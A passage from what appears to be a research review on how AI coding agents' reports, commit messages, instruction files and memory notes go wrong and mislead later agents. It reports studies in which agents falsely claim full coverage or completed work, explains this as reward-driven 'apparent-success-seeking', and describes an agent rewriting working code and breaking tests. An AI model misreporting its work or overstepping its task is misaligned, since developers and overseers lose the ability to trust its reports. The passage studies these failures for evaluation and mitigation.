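Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file, a ratio of about 1.8. They missed more because they had read less. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap in their coverage missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hardest to spot. The ratio between the first two groups isn't adjusted for such differences between tasks. Readers of the reports that admitted a gap knew that the review was incomplete and could look further.

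Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents report more honestly when they share the reading with subagents, further agents that each take on part of the work. In 1,200 additional runs with six of the models, they either required or forbade subagents. Subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. Among the reviews that stayed incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. A developer who required subagents would get misleading reports less often, but if a review was incomplete, they could rely even less on its report to disclose the gap.

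These rates don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and spread the evidence over many files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. The judge gave the same label all eight times in 91.1% of incomplete runs, but this consistency doesn't show that a person would have chosen the same labels.

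The rate of contradicted reports was lower in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), where coding agents built or improved other agents. The paper compared their final reports with the logs, the finished programs and the feedback that the coding agents had received. These records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on improved ones. All nine contradicted reports said that the work was complete, and no report that admitted a partial failure was contradicted. In another part of the test, coding agents added features to existing agents, and 13 of the 33 modified agents later reported outcomes that their own logs or saved state contradicted.

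### Training and the appearance of success

A model that can read a log correctly may still misreport its own, and the most common explanation is its training. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a Redwood Research post from April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader can't easily check the work, an agent that skips the hardest part and reports completion may score as well as one that finishes, and better than one that admits the gap. Over many tasks, the model would learn to appear successful even when it hasn't finished the work.

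According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what tools would output. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. Greenblatt found that agents, when asked directly, typically admitted at once that they hadn't finished, which suggests that they could have said so in their reports.

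But nobody has tested whether this pressure caused the results in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues offer a second explanation, in which no grader was fooled. The training tasks may have been short enough that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would have appeared only on longer tasks. Greenblatt's evidence is mostly personal experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks with little supervision. He expects the problem to be much rarer when a developer works closely with an agent on ordinary programming.

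Some unfaithful reports may be plain mistakes, which agents can make without being rewarded for looking successful. The agent in the database case seems to have misunderstood the code. In OverclaimBench's proof task, some agents read a defective step, restated it in its correct form and approved it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in front of them.

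Changing the rewards may help, but it hasn't been tested well yet. OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. This doesn't show that the training failed, because the benchmark's tasks are long but possible, and Smyth and colleagues didn't test an otherwise similar model without the training.

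Developers now describe the problem in their system cards, which they publish to document a model's testing and risks. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a measure of "false completion claims". In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Smyth and colleagues quote no rates from the cards, so these acknowledgements confirm that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

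### Why the rates differ so much

Two studies of coding agents in everyday use found very different rates of misreporting in the same collection of logs, SWE-chat. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a model judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions, whereas Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports they examined.

The main difference is the threshold. Transluce counted overselling as severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or if it was flagrant, as when an agent sees a test fail and reports success. It instructed its judge not to count honest mistakes as severe. Yang and colleagues would count the claim about the database tables, but it probably wouldn't count toward the 1.8%, because the agent appears to have believed it. In another of Transluce's examples, an agent listed a new menu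 link as "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page. Transluce classified this as overselling, but not as severe.

The difference in unit has the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues took only one report from each session, though a session can contain many. If they had counted every session with an unfaithful claim anywhere in it, their rate would probably have been higher than 37%.

The finding that 1.7% of agents' pull request descriptions clearly didn't fit the code also reflects a high threshold, since the formula used to find them couldn't detect most false details. The hallucination rate of about 20% for commit messages comes from much weaker models that wrote short texts, each about a single diff. Tang and colleagues' 22.58% is a share of complaints, so its closeness to that rate is a coincidence.

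A work report also has more chances to be wrong than a commit message. The reports in FaithDetector's test averaged nearly six checkable claims, and about 20% of the claims were unfaithful. If the errors had been spread at random, about 73% of the reports would have contained at least one. Only about half that many did, so the errors must be concentrated in certain reports. Most reports had no errors, while 57 had three or more.

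The 37% figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether to check an agent's report before relying on it. The 1.8% figure is closer to how often a session includes overselling that does serious damage or looks like deliberate deception.

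## Experiments in which a later agent relies on the record

A false sentence in a record does harm only when somebody acts on it. To learn what agents do with such sentences, researchers give an agent a task and a record, then change or remove the record and compare the results. So far they have tested generated commit messages, instruction files and stored notes. People wrote some of these texts, so not every result applies directly to model-written records.

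### Repairing a fault with a generated history

Coding agents often deliver one large change that mixes several purposes, such as a new feature and some tidying. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, built a system called RucTangle that divides such a change into smaller commits without altering the final code. It works in four steps:

1. An agent reads the change and the project's code, groups the edits by purpose, puts the groups in order and writes a commit message for each.
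2. The system applies the commits one at a time and checks after each one that the project's tests still load.
3. If they don't, it reorders the commits, then has the agent revise the plan up to twice, and finally merges neighbouring commits until the check passes.
4. If the original change broke any tests, the system runs Git's "bisect" command. Bisect tries the failing tests on a version in the middle of the history, rules out the half that can't contain the fault, and repeats this until one commit remains.

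They built a second system, TangleEval, to test whether such a history is useful. It uses 453 changes by coding agents, each of which broke previously passing tests. Other agents had 80 steps to repair each change, starting from the same broken code with either no divided history or RucTangle's commits, messages and bisect result. A repair succeeded if it fixed all the failing tests and broke no others. The first two models in the table made three attempts at each of the 453 repairs, and the other four made one attempt at each of 150.

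| Repair model | Success without history | Success with history | Original failures all fixed, without history | Original failures all fixed, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% | 32.8% | 39.7% |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 36.0% | 41.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% | 72.0% | 79.3% |
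| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% | 70.7% | 79.3% |

Success rose with the history for four of the six models. All six fixed the original failures more often, but five also broke other tests more often, which cancelled the gain for DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna. Some differences are tiny, such as GPT-6-Luna's 73 successful repairs with the history and 75 without it, which could easily be chance. The three models that did best without the history gained least from it, so the benefit may be smaller still for the strongest current models.

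The experiment doesn't show how much the commit messages contributed, because Jiang and colleagues never left them out when they gave the repair agents the diffs and the bisect result. Two competing systems, Armchr and Atomizer, supplied commits and messages but no bisect result. Both raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success only to 28.8%, and Nemotron's to 31.3% and 32.3% respectively. The bisect result may therefore account for much of RucTangle's advantage, although the three systems also divide the changes differently.

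An experiment on code comments comes closer to isolating the effect of text. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues (2026) gave two older models faulty Java functions to repair, with and without comments written by GPT-3.5. Accuracy as much as tripled when the models had comments in both training and testing. But GPT-3.5 had written the comments from the corrected functions, so they described what the code should do and may have given away part of the repair. An agent describing its own faulty change has no corrected version to work from.

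One of Jiang and colleagues' cases shows how an accurate commit message might help. An agent working on pydantic-xml, a library for reading XML data, had added a call that marks input as processed and also erases it. The agent had placed this call before the code that reads the input. In an attempt without the history, Qwen3-Coder-Next deleted the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others. In an attempt with the history, it found the reason for the call in the commit message and moved the call after the reading step, and all the tests passed. The message may not have made the difference, because Qwen had also worked out the call's purpose from the code's documentation in the attempt without the history.

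### A false reason for a deletion

In another case, the reason in the commit message was false. It comes from poethepoet, an open-source Python project:

1. A coding agent mistakenly deleted the code that adds line breaks at the end of the program's help text. Eight tests that had passed now failed.
2. RucTangle's agent divided the change into commits. In the message for the commit with the deletion, it called the line breaks "redundant" because "callers already handle line breaks." They didn't, which is why the tests failed.
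3. Bisect correctly picked out this commit, and Qwen3-Coder-Next received the result along with the message.
4. Qwen found the deleted code and proposed restoring it, which was the right repair. Then it went back to the message and wondered whether the tests should change instead. It kept proposing the repair and doubting it, and kept recounting the line breaks, until it ran out of steps. It hadn't changed any code.
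5. In a second attempt, with the same commit and message, Qwen had similar doubts but eventually restored the code. All eight tests passed and no others broke.

Qwen didn't accept the false reason in either attempt, but in the first it spent so long considering it that the repair failed. Nemotron fixed all eight tests in each of its three attempts with the history, but in none of the three without it. In one attempt, it considered a different line as the possible cause, but left it alone after checking an earlier version of the file and finding that the line predated the fault. The diffs and earlier versions were useful to Nemotron even though one message was wrong.

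This commit message would have passed many of the usual checks. It describes what changed and gives a reason that is plausible to anyone who sees only the diff. RucTangle's agent hadn't made the change and didn't use the test results when it divided the commits, so it had to infer a purpose for a deletion that was a mistake.

Jiang and colleagues looked for cases among repairs that turned out differently with and without the history, and they didn't vary the quality of the messages. The case therefore doesn't show how often a false message causes a repair to fail. To measure that, researchers would have to give agents the same commits with accurate, false and missing messages.

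### Instruction files that contradict the code

Researchers have run more controlled experiments on instruction files. These files go out of date when the code changes and nobody updates them. Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that Treude and Baltes ran an automatic checker on 356 public projects, and that in 23.0% of them it found instruction files mentioning code the project no longer has.

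For their own experiment, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one set of conventions and the existing code consistently followed another. For example, the file might prescribe `print` for progress messages while every module used Python's logging system. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) each had to add a feature that required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. Each kind of choice was reversed in some projects, with the file prescribing logging and the code using `print`, for instance, so a model's general preference for logging couldn't determine the overall result.

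The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Xu and Wu then repeated the runs with one sentence added to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The added sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to list the disagreements in its final reply. The experiment had 320 runs, counting both agents, both conditions and two runs of each.

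| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex, without the sentence | Codex, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

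For both agents together, the sentence raised agreement with the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Claude Code named the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of its 80 runs without the sentence, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. In one reply, it treated the existing modules as the ones breaking the rules. Codex did more damage, because in a quarter of its runs it rewrote working code to match the file. In one project, it replaced a definition that the tests depended on, and the tests could no longer load it. The project's original tests failed in 17 of these 20 runs.

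Xu and Wu attribute the file's influence to how it reaches the model. Claude Code inserts the instruction file into a user message before the task, under a heading with an instruction to follow it exactly. The model receives the existing code as tool output each time the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a stranger can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. The same ranking favors an outdated description of the code, if it is phrased as a command, over the code itself.

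The effect of the added sentence fits this explanation, because the sentence also arrives as an instruction. Codex doesn't add Claude Code's emphatic heading, yet it followed the file even more often, so the heading can't be the main cause. But a simpler explanation also fits the result. The agents may have thought the written rule was what the maintainers wanted, and the added sentence would have corrected that impression too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by delivering the same rule as tool output and seeing whether agents still follow it.

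An agent is sometimes right to follow the file. Maintainers may record a new convention there before they convert the old code, which creates the same conflict. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date. In a partly converted project, an agent that followed their sentence would keep writing code in the old style.

Xu and Wu built on *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), in which agents followed a written standard over contradicting code in all 39 trials. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested agents without a standard. Agents wrote the better form of code in 100% of decisions when they had a correct standard, in 33% when they had only the existing code to guide them, and in none when the standard prescribed the worse form. In that test, deleting the wrong standard would have been better than leaving it.

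Both studies used conflicts that the researchers had constructed, not records that a model had written about real work. Still, Claude Code and Codex load the project's whole instruction file, so a later agent receives a line added by an earlier agent in the same way as one written by a maintainer. If Xu and Wu's explanation is right, when an agent writes a guess into that file as a rule, later agents will give the guess more weight than the code itself.

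### Outdated lines that lead nowhere

An agent that follows a wrong convention can still produce code that runs, but a wrong path or command usually fails as soon as the agent tries it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) examined three real lines from instruction files that were correct until maintainers moved the files they referred to. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 planted bugs with each line left outdated, corrected or removed, in 732 runs overall. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

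| Line in the instruction file | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a piece of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used an outdated line when the task led them to what the line described. Every task with the outdated test command ended with running tests, so almost every run used that command. The outdated procedure gave the location of some code, and agents relied on it most when the bug report was vague. They never used the third outdated line, which named a file, because none of those tasks required that file.

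The outdated test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so the test program found no tests and stopped with an error. The error was easy to miss because the agents had passed the output through a second command that shortens long text. That second command worked, so the system reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the finished repair ran no tests. This never happened in its 40 runs with the corrected command.

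The agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs with each version of the test command. The outdated command's output mentioned that no tests had run, and Sonnet went on to run real tests in all 40 of its runs. With the outdated command, Sonnet took about two more actions, such as running a command or opening a file, than its usual six. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no difference in effort for Haiku or for the other two lines. But an agent that stopped after the outdated command could have reported that its fix was tested when no tests had run.

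In the 133 runs that used an outdated line, the agents got past it 130 times but mentioned the problem in only 21 final reports. The task didn't ask them to suggest a correction or edit the file, and none did, so the next agent would run into the same problem.

Correcting such a line is better than deleting it. When the procedure was removed, agents still guessed the old folder from the code's layout in 20 of 80 runs. When the test command was removed, Sonnet needed as many actions as with the outdated command, because it had to work out how to run the tests itself.

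### Instruction files and notes by models

Many agents can write an instruction file for a project on request, and their makers recommend having them do so. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. Four coding agents worked on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had added their own instruction files.

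On average, the model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37), so the files may have had no effect on success. They raised the cost of a task by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which wasn't significant either (p = 0.21), but they did significantly better than the model-written files (p = 0.038).

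The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python packages, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more of the project. Most of the files included an overview of the code, but the overviews didn't help the agents reach the relevant code files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't check whether the model-written files were accurate, so the result isn't evidence that errors caused the drop. Even an accurate overview may only repeat what an agent can find for itself. The models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are about a year old, and newer ones may write more useful files.

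Notes from earlier tasks can contain things that the code doesn't, such as which repair failed last time. In *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked through a project's past tasks in order while a memory system stored notes, which the agent then used on a later task. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without notes, a memory system called A-Mem raised its success rate from 35.3% to 40.4% when all the earlier tasks were related to the new one. Gains on some tasks added 11.4 points to the overall rate, and losses on others subtracted 6.3. When the history also included unrelated tasks, the gains fell to 10.4 points and the losses grew to 7.6.

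Some of the gains and losses must be chance, because the agent doesn't solve the same tasks every time. But Chen and colleagues found failures on tasks the agent could solve without notes, which they attribute mainly to the agent reusing a note without checking whether it applied. A note can therefore mislead an agent on a later task even if it was true of the task it came from.

### When agents check a record

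Agents are most likely to question a record when acting on it visibly fails. The outdated test command pointed to a missing folder, and agents worked around it. Nothing failed when agents followed the wrong convention, because code that prints progress messages runs as well as code that logs them. In the poethepoet case, the failing tests contradicted the message, and Qwen at least considered the right repair.

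If nothing fails, an agent has to choose which statements to check, and it may choose badly. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with scripted business decisions, not software projects. An agent inherited six one-line notes, each linked to the record it came from, and could open only two of the records. One note prohibited reusing a discount because it had driven customers away. In half of the trials, a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, and the agent would see the withdrawal if it followed that note's link.

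In the main experiment, six models followed the link in only 20.1% of trials. When the prohibition was out of date, they still obeyed it in 77.3% of trials. Agents that saw the correction usually followed it, doing so in all 32 trials in which they chose to open the right record and in 145 of 150 trials in which it was opened for them.

The prohibition itself seems to have discouraged checking. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning in that note with neutral facts, the agents opened its source in 66.9% of trials. They also reached the prohibition's source more often when they could make more checks: in 5.3% of trials with one check, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four.

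In a related test, a one-sentence instruction to first check any note that forbids an available option eliminated the failure, raising correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. Showing the date of the latest record beside each note didn't help. However, the test favoured the instruction because the outdated note prohibited the very option that the situation made attractive. An outdated rule might be much harder to pick out among the hundreds in a real project.

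Opening the source isn't always enough either. Xu and Wu's agents read the code that contradicted the file and still followed the file. Nakayashiki's agents nearly always accepted the correction, probably in part because the archive marked the newer record as current. The code had no such mark. The sentence that Xu and Wu added similarly indicated which source to follow.

Nakayashiki's agents rarely checked prohibitions like the one in the library's instruction file, "Never set the payment timeout below 30 seconds", and a later agent can obey that rule without any test failing.

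## How errors persist when records are rewritten from records

Agents also write new records from old ones. A changelog tool works from commit messages, an agent editing an instruction file starts from the existing version, and a memory system merges last week's notes with today's. The next agent to tidy the library's instruction file will probably keep the line about thirty seconds. It may also add the reason given in the commit message, without knowing whether the earlier agent had evidence for it or guessed.

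### A simple model of repeated rewriting

Suppose that a record is a list of statements, and that agents rewrite it again and again, each working from the previous version. Every rewrite makes a share h of the true statements false and corrects a share c of the false ones. If e(t) is the false share after t rewrites, then:

```
e(t+1) = e(t) × (1 − c) + (1 − e(t)) × h
```

The first part counts the false statements that stay false, and the second counts the true ones that become false. The false share stops changing when corrections equal new errors, or e × c = (1 − e) × h, which gives e = h/(h + c). The table shows the false share for a record that starts without errors, with h = 5%.

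| Correction rate c | After 1 rewrite | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 15% | 19% | 20% | 20% |

Without corrections, more careful rewriting only delays the loss of accuracy. Halving h to 2.5% lowers the false share after ten rewrites from 40% to 22%, but the share still climbs toward 100% as rewrites continue. An agent that has only the previous version may notice contradictions within it, but otherwise has little basis for correcting anything. So c will be close to zero unless the agent can consult the evidence.

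The values are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured h and c for commit messages or changelogs. The model also assumes that:

- no statements enter or leave the record
- each statement is simply true or false, with no degrees of certainty
- h and c are the same for every statement and every rewrite
- each statement changes independently of the others, however many copies of it exist
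- the facts themselves don't change
- the record has no influence on the evidence that later writers use

Experiments contradict most of these assumptions, but almost all of those experiments used games, dialogue or ordinary prose, not software projects.

### Translating a text a hundred times

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) came close to the model's conditions in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, because each rewrite started only from the previous version. They took 150 short passages from each of three collections (news articles, book summaries and film scripts). Small language models translated each passage from English into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then split the English versions into single statements and checked each one against the original passage. The share of statements that the original supported corresponds to 1 − e(t).

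In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced by ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock came loose from it. After a hundred rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion.

The damage depended heavily on the translation route. By the study's measure of average decline, news articles lost accuracy about five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. The steepest decline came when two models took turns and each round passed through four other languages. After ten rounds, or fifty translations, the original supported only 5.4% of the statements. The simple model gives the same result with an h of about 6% per translation and no corrections.

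But h wasn't always constant. When Mohamed and colleagues nearly eliminated the randomness in the model's word choice, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds of translation through French and then held steady, presumably because the model had reached a wording that it could translate back and forth without further change. A stricter prompt also slowed the decline. Accuracy fell too when models rephrased English texts without translating them, which is closer to how agents rewrite project records.

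The models had only seven to nine billion parameters and are now old, and no project rewrites its changelog a hundred times. So the result is best read as showing that small changes add up when no writer can see the original.

### Handing over unfinished work

Agents often have to pass on something they're still working out, such as the cause of a fault that appears only at the end of the month. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested such handovers with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In one game, a player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The screen doesn't explain that two of the lamps show how to set the dials, or that the buttons work only in a certain order and within a time limit. All the rules of a game fit in a 300-character note, and even the weakest model tested won almost every time when given such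 a note.

Liu compared a single player, who played a game eight times and remembered everything, with a chain of eight players. Each player in the chain played once and wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The starting position changed every time, so only knowledge of the rules could help the next player.

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single player. For four of them, the eighth player in the chain scored about as well as the single player did after four games. For the other two, the eighth player scored about as well as the single player did after two and a half or three games. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single player gained from experience.

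Liu then changed what the players and note-writers could read. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, from 0 to 5, in the second half of the eight games. It covers the ten games in which this model's chain lost most.

| What each new player receives | What the writer of the note can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A note of 300 characters | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of 300 characters | The full record of all games so far | 3.47 |
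| The full record of all earlier games | No note | 4.29 |
| Everything, because the player never changes | No note | 4.24 |

A newcomer with the full record did as well as the player who had been there throughout, so changing the player did not lower the score. Compressing the full record into a note lowered it by 0.82. Writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82, which is 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which also used the full record less well.

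The 70% is probably somewhat too high, because Liu calculated it on the games with the largest losses. Some of those games were presumably included because the chain happened to play them badly, and new runs would have gone better even without the full record. Across all 56 games, access to the full record still recovered 61% of Sol's loss.

Other remedies were less effective. Liu asked the writers to revise the old note instead of starting a new one, and to keep a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but neither request helped much. Longer notes did help. An ordinary note of 1,500 characters scored 3.83, probably because it had room for observations the writer couldn't yet explain. Short notes tend to leave these out, so the next player can't compare them with new observations.

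Liu also graded the notes rule by rule, which allows a comparison with the simple model. For Sol and Astra respectively, a rule that was correct in one note stayed correct in the next in 89% and 87% of cases. The next note corrected a wrong rule in 16% and 20% of cases, repeated it in 60% and 49%, and presumably left it out in the rest. By the second half of a chain, the notes gave about half of the rules correctly and 4% to 6% wrongly, so well over 40% were missing. Omission is therefore the largest problem in these notes, and the simple model excludes it by assuming that no statements enter or leave the record.

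False statements were more common in the hardest games. In the ten games where Sol's chain lost most, 18% of the late notes' content was false and 16% was true rules. Nearly all the rest described events in a single game. Liu connects the losses to earlier theory, which predicts that chains of learners drift away from the evidence and toward what the learners already expect. If this also happens in software projects, repeated rewriting would favour plausible reasons over unusual ones, even when the unusual ones were correct.

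Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in software engineering. The games were small, and 300 characters is much less than most instruction files contain. But many agent systems update a running summary by adding new work to the old one, even within a single task. If a similar loss occurs there, it would help to keep the full record and give it to whoever writes the next summary.

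### Loss of doubt

A rewrite can keep the content of a statement and drop the doubt attached to it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, which extract facts from conversations and store them for later use. Ten constructed cases included a passing remark that Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both products turned the remark into a flat statement every time, such as "Alice's clearance is admin". A simple store that kept each remark word for word never did. Both products ran on the same underlying model, so this result may partly reflect that model.

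To test whether the wording mattered, Kwon put the false claim about Alice in the prompts of five models that had to approve or refuse requests for access. When the claim was stated without qualification, every model wrongly approved 81% of the requests. The rate was no higher because some requests needed more than an administrator's rights. With "probably" added, the rate fell to zero for the two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the others. When the claim was marked as recorded but never verified, no model approved more than 1%.

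The source of the claim made much less difference. Four of the five models approved about as many requests when the prompt attributed the flat claim to a user as when it gave no source. This suggests that attributing a claim in a project record ("according to the commit message") may do less to make a later agent cautious than hedging it ("possibly").

A record can also become false without a planted remark or a rewrite, because the facts can change. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice had been an administrator but later lost that role. Both products updated their records if the same conversation mentioned the change. If the change happened elsewhere, they kept the old fact without marking it as out of date, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The simple model leaves out this kind of error because the facts in it don't change.

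Dialogue memories can become less accurate about when events happened, and whether they happened at all, each time a system rewrites them. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tracked memories as they were extracted from a conversation and then repeatedly merged. With Gemma as the writer, 15.8% of the newly extracted memories misstated whether an event was planned, uncertain or completed, and by the fourth round 78.1% did. For Qwen, the figure rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. Errors about when an event happened grew almost as much. In one example, a woman who hoped to set up a sports academy was recorded as already building it.

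These increases are larger than a constant rate would produce. Even if the extraction and four rounds of merging each changed 15.8% of the statements that were still correct, only 58% would have been wrong at the end. But Liu and Zhao don't claim that repetition caused the trend, because the sets of memories and the writers' settings also differed between rounds.

In the library's project, the first agent might have written that the payment failures were "possibly due to slow answers at the end of the month". A changelog tool that shortened this to "due to slow answers at the end of the month" would keep every other detail but remove the only sign that the agent was guessing. The shorter sentence would be an unsupported claim, and a later writer would have no reason to check it.

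### False corroboration

Kwon found that when the prompt also included a reliable staff directory, all three models tested this way compared it with the false memory and approved no wrong requests. But a second source helps only if it is independent of the first. For example, the library's reason for the longer timeout appears in both the commit message and the pull request description. If later agents copy it into the changelog and the instruction file, it will appear in four places, all depending on one sentence that may have been a guess.

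Agreement among agents is much stronger evidence when they work independently. If five agents each independently had a 20% chance of making the same mistake, all five would make it about 0.03% of the time. If four of them copied the first, all five would be wrong 20% of the time. An agent that settled disagreements by counting records could even replace a correct statement with a false one that had been copied more often. The simple model's correction rate would then depend on how often an error had already been copied.

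*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) studies systems that decide which of agents' observations to store as lasting memories. The paper's system, GovMem, groups observations that came from the same source, prompt or tool instead of counting them separately. It also looks for evidence against each claim, then stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person. In simulated data, 59.7% of the memories stored by counting repetitions were false, compared with 4.0% of those stored by GovMem. The test favoured GovMem because the simulation contained exactly the kinds of repetition it was built to detect.

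They also had people label 120 candidate memories from their own project's agent records and reports. The table compares several ways of choosing among these memories.

| Method | Unsafe, as a share of memories stored | Valid memories stored | Candidates sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Count distinct sources and check the scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
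| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Send everything that isn't independent to a person | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |

GovMem was no safer than the simple rule in the last row, and it needed more human work. It also did worse on the 35 candidates that Qi and colleagues set aside for a final test, where 11.1% of the memories it stored were unsafe. Counting distinct sources helped little, probably because two sources can share a prompt or repeat the same tool output.

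The most relevant results for software come from the logs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Qi and colleagues selected 133 candidate memories from these logs. Human reviewers judged none of them safe to store automatically, rejecting 114 and marking the other 19 for further review. Eleven candidates had passed an automatic check for evidence of verification, but that evidence was mostly standard test output, file listings or the agent's own account of its debugging. The researchers deliberately selected doubtful and high-impact cases, so the result doesn't estimate how often coding agents' notes in general are safe to store. The reviewers agreed on only 58.6% of the labels before discussion, but there was no candidate they both judged safe.

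### Error reproduction

Deleting a wrong statement may not get rid of it if it has already influenced the work. Suppose a developer doubts the rule about thirty seconds and deletes it from the library's instruction file. By then, agents that followed the rule may have given every other payment function a timeout of at least thirty seconds. An agent that later studies the code for conventions could see a consistent pattern and write the same rule again. The code would support the new rule, but only because earlier agents had followed the old one.

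Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the term "error reproduction" for a cycle in which an agent draws a wrong rule from its records, follows it in later tasks, and can then draw the same rule again from the records of those tasks. The simple model leaves out this cycle because it assumes that what the record contains doesn't affect the evidence later writers have.

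It is plausible that wrong rules lead agents to write more wrong rules, but the evidence so far is weak. Wang and colleagues marked a stored rule as suspect if tasks that used it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of their six settings, new rules were more often suspect when the agent had drawn them from work done under a suspect rule, by as much as 55 percentage points. But some rules may look bad only because agents retrieve them for hard tasks, and the new rules would come from equally hard tasks. Wang and colleagues also don't report the group sizes. They didn't run a direct test, which would plant a wrong rule, let an agent work under it, delete it, and count how often the agent wrote it again.

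Wang and colleagues tested a possible remedy, which they call Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps the raw records of its tasks and their outcomes. For each new task, it can write guidance from the most relevant records, and it discards the guidance afterward. They compared this with keeping only raw records, only derived rules, or both. Three models worked through ten rounds of training tasks in simulated households, an online shop and elementary science, all presented as text.

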